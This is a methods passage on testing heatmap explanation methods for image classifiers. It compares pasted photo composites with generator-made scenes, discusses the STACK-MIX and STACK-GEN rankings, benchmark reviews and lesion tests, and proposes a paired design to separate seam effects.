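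## Choosing between composites and generated scenes

The same scores apply to composites and generated scenes. Composites give exact positions and can use photographs from the classifier's own dataset. Generated scenes look more natural, but they take more work and are harder to reproduce. The choice matters more when the classifier can use the whole picture than when the tester has cut a region's connections to it. In the second case, any brightness the explanation shows in that region is wrong, whatever the picture looks like.

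### Practical differences

| | Composites | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Exact to the pixel for each piece | Approximate with a prompt or boxes, exact for the edited area with inpainting |
| Realism | Real objects, but with seams and often mismatched light or scale | Continuous light and background, but with occasional defects and faint traces of the generator |
| Context | The tester can keep an object's surroundings or replace them | The generator chooses surroundings that suit the object |
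| Cost | Little computing, but cut-outs need outlined objects | Many candidates, software to find the objects, and more checking by eye |
| Rejected pictures | Usually few, mostly because of badly cropped objects | Often half or more |
| Reproducibility | A list of photographs and cutting coordinates is enough | Others need the finished pictures, because the generator may change |
| New dataset | Mosaics work with any labelled photographs | The generator must be able to draw the classes |

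Position is the hardest thing to control in a generated scene. *DifFRACT* (2026) calls spatial composition a known weakness of text-to-image models and describes an attempt to correct it by adjusting a model's internal features. The researchers found features that respond to the words "left" and "right". Strongly suppressing the "left" feature made a red house and a blue car swap sides. But the method works only within a narrow range of strengths. The weakest setting tested left the arrangement unchanged in 98.8% of pictures, and a setting ten times stronger ruined 59 of 80.

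A test set made with a commercial generator is hard to extend. Taimeskhanov and colleagues published the STACK-GEN pictures, so anyone can rerun the test, but new pictures may not match the old ones. ChatGPT rewrote each prompt before DALL·E 3 received it, so the short published template doesn't include the final instructions. OpenAI can also change or withdraw either model. If a method scored differently on the new pictures, the generator might be the reason.

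A tester should therefore save the final prompts, the model version, the random seeds where available, and all later crops and edits. A downloadable generator avoids most of the problem. Testers who train the generator themselves should also save the trained weights, because Wilming and colleagues report that their GAN's training results depended on the random seed.

A new dataset may also contain classes that the generator can't draw. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) describes a test that uses Stable Diffusion to replace highlighted parts of a photograph with something from the classifier's second-choice class. The test includes only photographs whose second-choice class Stable Diffusion can recognise. A similar rule could exclude most of a dataset of machine parts or rare insects. Mosaics don't have this limit, and *Classification Metrics for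 Image Explanations* uses the same four-image method for several datasets.

### The same ranking on STACK-MIX and STACK-GEN

STACK-MIX and STACK-GEN appear to be the only sets that allow a direct comparison between the two kinds of image. From best to worst, the order on both is HiResCAM, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM, Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Opti-CAM and Eigen-CAM. Spearman's rank correlation measures this agreement:

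$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of methods and $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s ranks on the two sets. Every difference is zero, so $\rho$ is 1, the highest possible value. HiResCAM has to score 0 on any picture, so we can't learn anything about the images from its rank. If the other seven methods were ranked at random on each set, the chance of the two orders matching would be 1 in 5,040.

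The exact match still involved some luck, because Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM are within about four points of each other on both sets. A new sample of pictures could easily swap two of them. Larger gaps, such as the one between these four and Eigen-CAM, are more dependable.

The scores are also close. Six of the seven failing methods scored between 0.2 and 1.4 points higher on the composites, while Eigen-CAM scored 4.1 points lower. If we treat the two sets as independent samples of 100 pictures, none of these differences is larger than 1.5 times its standard error.

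Grad-CAM's scores are good evidence that the visible seam did not cause the false highlighting. It scored 22.7 on STACK-MIX and 21.6 on STACK-GEN, which has no seam. If the seam had caused most of the brightness in the dead zone, the score should have been much lower on STACK-GEN.

It doesn't show that the seam had no effect, because the sets differ in other ways. The bottom of a STACK-MIX picture is the lowest strip of a photograph, which may show paws and grass, while the bottom of a STACK-GEN picture shows most of an animal. The seam could have raised the composites' scores while showing less of the animal lowered them by a similar amount.

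The agreement may not extend to other tests either. Both sets use the same network and layout, and both are used to test for the same fault, false highlighting in a dead zone. This fault can occur whenever filters respond to something in the dead zone, and they can respond to either a real paw or a generated one. In a test such as BAM, where the classifier can use every pixel, an odd outline or a missing background can change what the classifier relies on, and therefore which heatmap is correct.

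### Sixteen test sets and a missing combination

The February 2026 review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues gives a wider view, although it doesn't include STACK-MIX or STACK-GEN. It classifies 16 sets of test images by seven features:

- the type of object or image
- its position
- the background
- how the designers decide what the correct explanation is
- whether that explanation is a mask, a ranking or a set of numbers
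- whether the procedure works on other datasets
- how the test scores a heatmap

Most of the sets define and score correct explanations in similar ways. Twelve define the correct explanation as a mask, and thirteen score how well the heatmap lines up with a region.

Different explanation methods nevertheless perform best on different sets. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that performance depends heavily on the classifier and the dataset. The kind of fault under test probably matters too. Grad-CAM does well on mosaics of different classes but highlights the wrong photograph when DiFull repeats a class, even though both tests use ordinary photographs. The sets also differ in their networks, layouts and scores, so their different rankings are weak evidence about the choice of images.

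Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also notice that some methods never come first, and suggest that these may be unreliable. That suspicion is reasonable for a method that many studies tested. But while Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients each appear in 11 of the 16 studies, many of the 32 methods appear in only one or two and had little chance to come first.

No set in their classification combines real images with freely placed elements. All five sets of real images use fixed layouts, and the ten sets with freely placed elements all use simple or complex figures. The association between type and position is 0.88, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

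Part of this gap comes from labelling. BAM pastes objects cut from photographs at random places in photographed scenes, but the review counts the resulting images as complex figures. Counting them as real images instead lowers the association from 0.88 to 0.75. The review also counts a set of handwritten digits as real images. The rest of the gap arises because whole photographs are rectangles, which fit most easily into a grid.

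None of the 16 sets has natural-looking scenes with an object in a freely chosen place and no pasted outline. Generated scenes could have all of these properties, but none of the review's descriptions mentions an image generator. STACK-GEN has a fixed layout, so the tester can't choose where the object goes. Inpainting an object into a real photograph is more promising, because the tester can put the mask anywhere and use pictures from the classifier's own dataset.

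However, the objects' positions may not stay random once the tester rejects failed images. A generator will probably succeed more often when asked for a dog on a lawn than for a dog in the sky above it. Most of the remaining dogs will then be near the bottom of the picture, and a heatmap that always favoured the bottom would score too well. The tester should compare the accepted positions with the requested ones and, if they differ, keep equal numbers of images with the object in each part of the picture.

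### Realistic or simple images

The main argument for testing on realistic images is that people use explanations on such images. Simple backgrounds can make a method look better than it is, as the lower scores on stadium photographs in SMERF suggest.

The argument for simple images is that a failure has fewer possible causes. If a heatmap misses a triangle that is the only clue to the class, the explanation method is probably at fault. If it misses a generated dog in a kitchen, the classifier may have used the dog's bowl, or the generator may have drawn an odd-looking dog. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* adds that removing an object from a natural photograph means inventing what was behind it, which can introduce artefacts. Software can re-render an artificial scene without the object.

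Simple images have their own weakness, because the important object is often also the most eye-catching one. *Feature salience* (2026) describes networks trained on three versions of a two-class task, in which translucent watermarks were absent, linked to the class or random. The explanation methods behaved much like edge-detection filters. They also gave the watermarks far less importance when bright pixels were encoded as small numbers instead of large ones. The researchers conclude that heatmaps depended more on how much a structure stood out than on what the network had learned about it.

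A method could therefore pass a simple test by highlighting whatever stands out. To prevent this, a test can add an equally noticeable object that doesn't affect the label, or make the important object faint. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reports that two standard edge filters failed completely on brain scans with artificial lesions that have no sharp borders. A method that finds these lesions must be doing more than detecting edges.

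Even in a simple setting, a classifier may not learn what its designer intended. *DECAF* (You, 2026) includes 135 classifiers trained on tables of data. Some were supposed to learn that a feature's effect reverses in a different context, but some of these learned to ignore the feature there. Simple pictures make such mistakes easier to detect, but the tester still has to look for them.

There is some evidence that broad findings from simple images carry over to photographs. On the rendered FunnyBirds images, BagNet, a network designed to be explainable, had the best average score. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) tested 23 explanation methods on ImageNet and found that networks of this kind, including BagNet, again did better than standard ones. These results don't show that the ranking of similar methods would stay the same.

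It makes sense to test on simple images first and add realistic ones later. A method that fails on a simple image with a well-checked answer has a problem that more realistic images won't fix. If a method passes on simple images but fails on realistic ones, the tester has to check whether the classifier's behaviour changed before blaming the method.

### Images for three common purposes

For false highlighting, a disconnected test on composites is usually enough. One clear failure proves that the method can highlight unused pixels, and testing more pictures shows how serious the problem is. If scores vary as much as Grad-CAM's did on STACK-MIX, the average over 20 pictures would be uncertain by about three points, which is easily enough precision to distinguish 22.7 from 0. A small set of generated scenes is still useful for ruling out the seam as the cause.

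To rank explanation methods for a particular classifier, the tester needs images like those the classifier will receive. Mosaics from its own dataset are a good first test, but they don't measure whether a method finds the right part of each photograph, so the tester also needs to test the methods on whole photographs.

Hesse and colleagues' 2024 method is a good choice. It divides a photograph into patches, blanks out one at a time, and records how far the logit falls. It then ranks the patches by these drops and compares that ranking with their ranking by total importance in the heatmap. Suppose the logit drops for four patches are 4, 5, 1 and 0, and the heatmap gives them total importance of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The two rankings differ only in the order of the first two patches, so the rank correlation is 0.8.

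Blank patches would normally be unfamiliar to the classifier, so Hesse and colleagues first train it further on images, half of which have one random patch blanked out. This took about seven hours for ResNet-50 and changed its accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.9%. But the tester is then explaining a slightly different classifier, and the test can't detect patches that matter only in combination. If mosaics and blanked patches both rank the same explanation method first, that is a much better reason to choose it than either result alone. If they don't, it is better to report both rankings than to average them.

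In medicine and other specialised fields, a ranking of explanation methods based on animal photographs may be misleading. LIME did worse than most other methods on the brain scans with artificial lesions, partly because lesions crossed the borders of the superpixels it works with. Tests for a specialised field should use images from that field and objects of realistic size and sharpness.

Experts can miss lesions or mark healthy tissue, so real scans with expert outlines are not a complete solution. Pasting a lesion from one patient's scan into another's can leave a border or put the lesion somewhere anatomically impossible. Generating a lesion inside a mask, as LLIFT does, is a better choice if specialists check the results. The tester should also include some simple artificial lesions, since failures on those are easier to interpret.

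*Auditing Sybil* (2026) is a useful example of the specialists' check. To study a network that predicts cancer risk, the researchers used a generative model to add and remove nodules in lung scans. Two radiologists tried to tell real healthy tissue from tissue with a nodule removed in 40 small volumes, half of each kind. Their accuracy was 57%, statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

This is encouraging but not conclusive. If both radiologists judged all 40 volumes, a true accuracy of nearly 70% would still be compatible with the result. A network may also detect traces that radiologists can't see.

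For added nodules, the radiologists compared 110 pairs of scans and looked for changes in the nodule's structure, signs of malignancy and fit with the background. The pairs covered 11 generator settings, and the researchers chose one of these for their later experiments. Other testers could copy this procedure, preferably with more pictures at the setting they choose.

### A paired comparison

A better comparison of composites and generated scenes would put the same classes in the same positions in both. STACK-MIX and STACK-GEN share their 100 classes but not the exact positions or sizes of the animals. For a network with a dead zone, the tester could proceed as follows:

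1. Generate a scene with two animals of the same class, one in the dead zone and one above it. Check the scene and record a box around each animal. Starting with the generated scene is easier because its positions are the hardest to control.
2. Find two photographs of the same class. Scale and shift each one until its animal's box closely matches the corresponding box in the scene, then join the photographs along the edge of the dead zone.
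3. Copy the generated scene and flip the part in the dead zone from left to right. The copy now has a seam, but it still contains the same generated animals at the same heights.
4. Process all three pictures in the same way, save them without loss, and score every explanation method on each. If any of the three is unusable, discard the whole group.

The flipped copy separates the effect of the seam from the effect of using photographs. Suppose two methods get the following average scores in the dead zone, where lower is better:

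| | Composite | Flipped scene | Original scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Method B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Method A looks worse than method B on the composites but better on the original scenes. The seam causes most of the change, raising A's score by 0.07, while replacing generated animals with photographed ones adds only 0.01. Without the flipped copy, the tester could not tell these two effects apart.

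Matching the pictures should also make the comparison more precise. With the existing sets, the difference between Grad-CAM's two averages has a standard error of about 1.8 points if the scores are independent. With 100 matched pairs, the standard error would fall to about 0.8 points if the scores within each pair had a correlation of 0.8.

The same design could work without a dead zone, but the tester would also need to compare the classifier's logits for the matched pictures. If the logit for "tabby cat" is 18 in the generated scene and 9 in the composite, the classifier responds differently to the two pictures, so a faithful heatmap may differ too. The tester should report pairs with similar logits separately, because differences between their heatmaps are more likely to come from the explanation method. Replacing each cat in turn would show whether the classifier relies on the same cat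 in both pictures.
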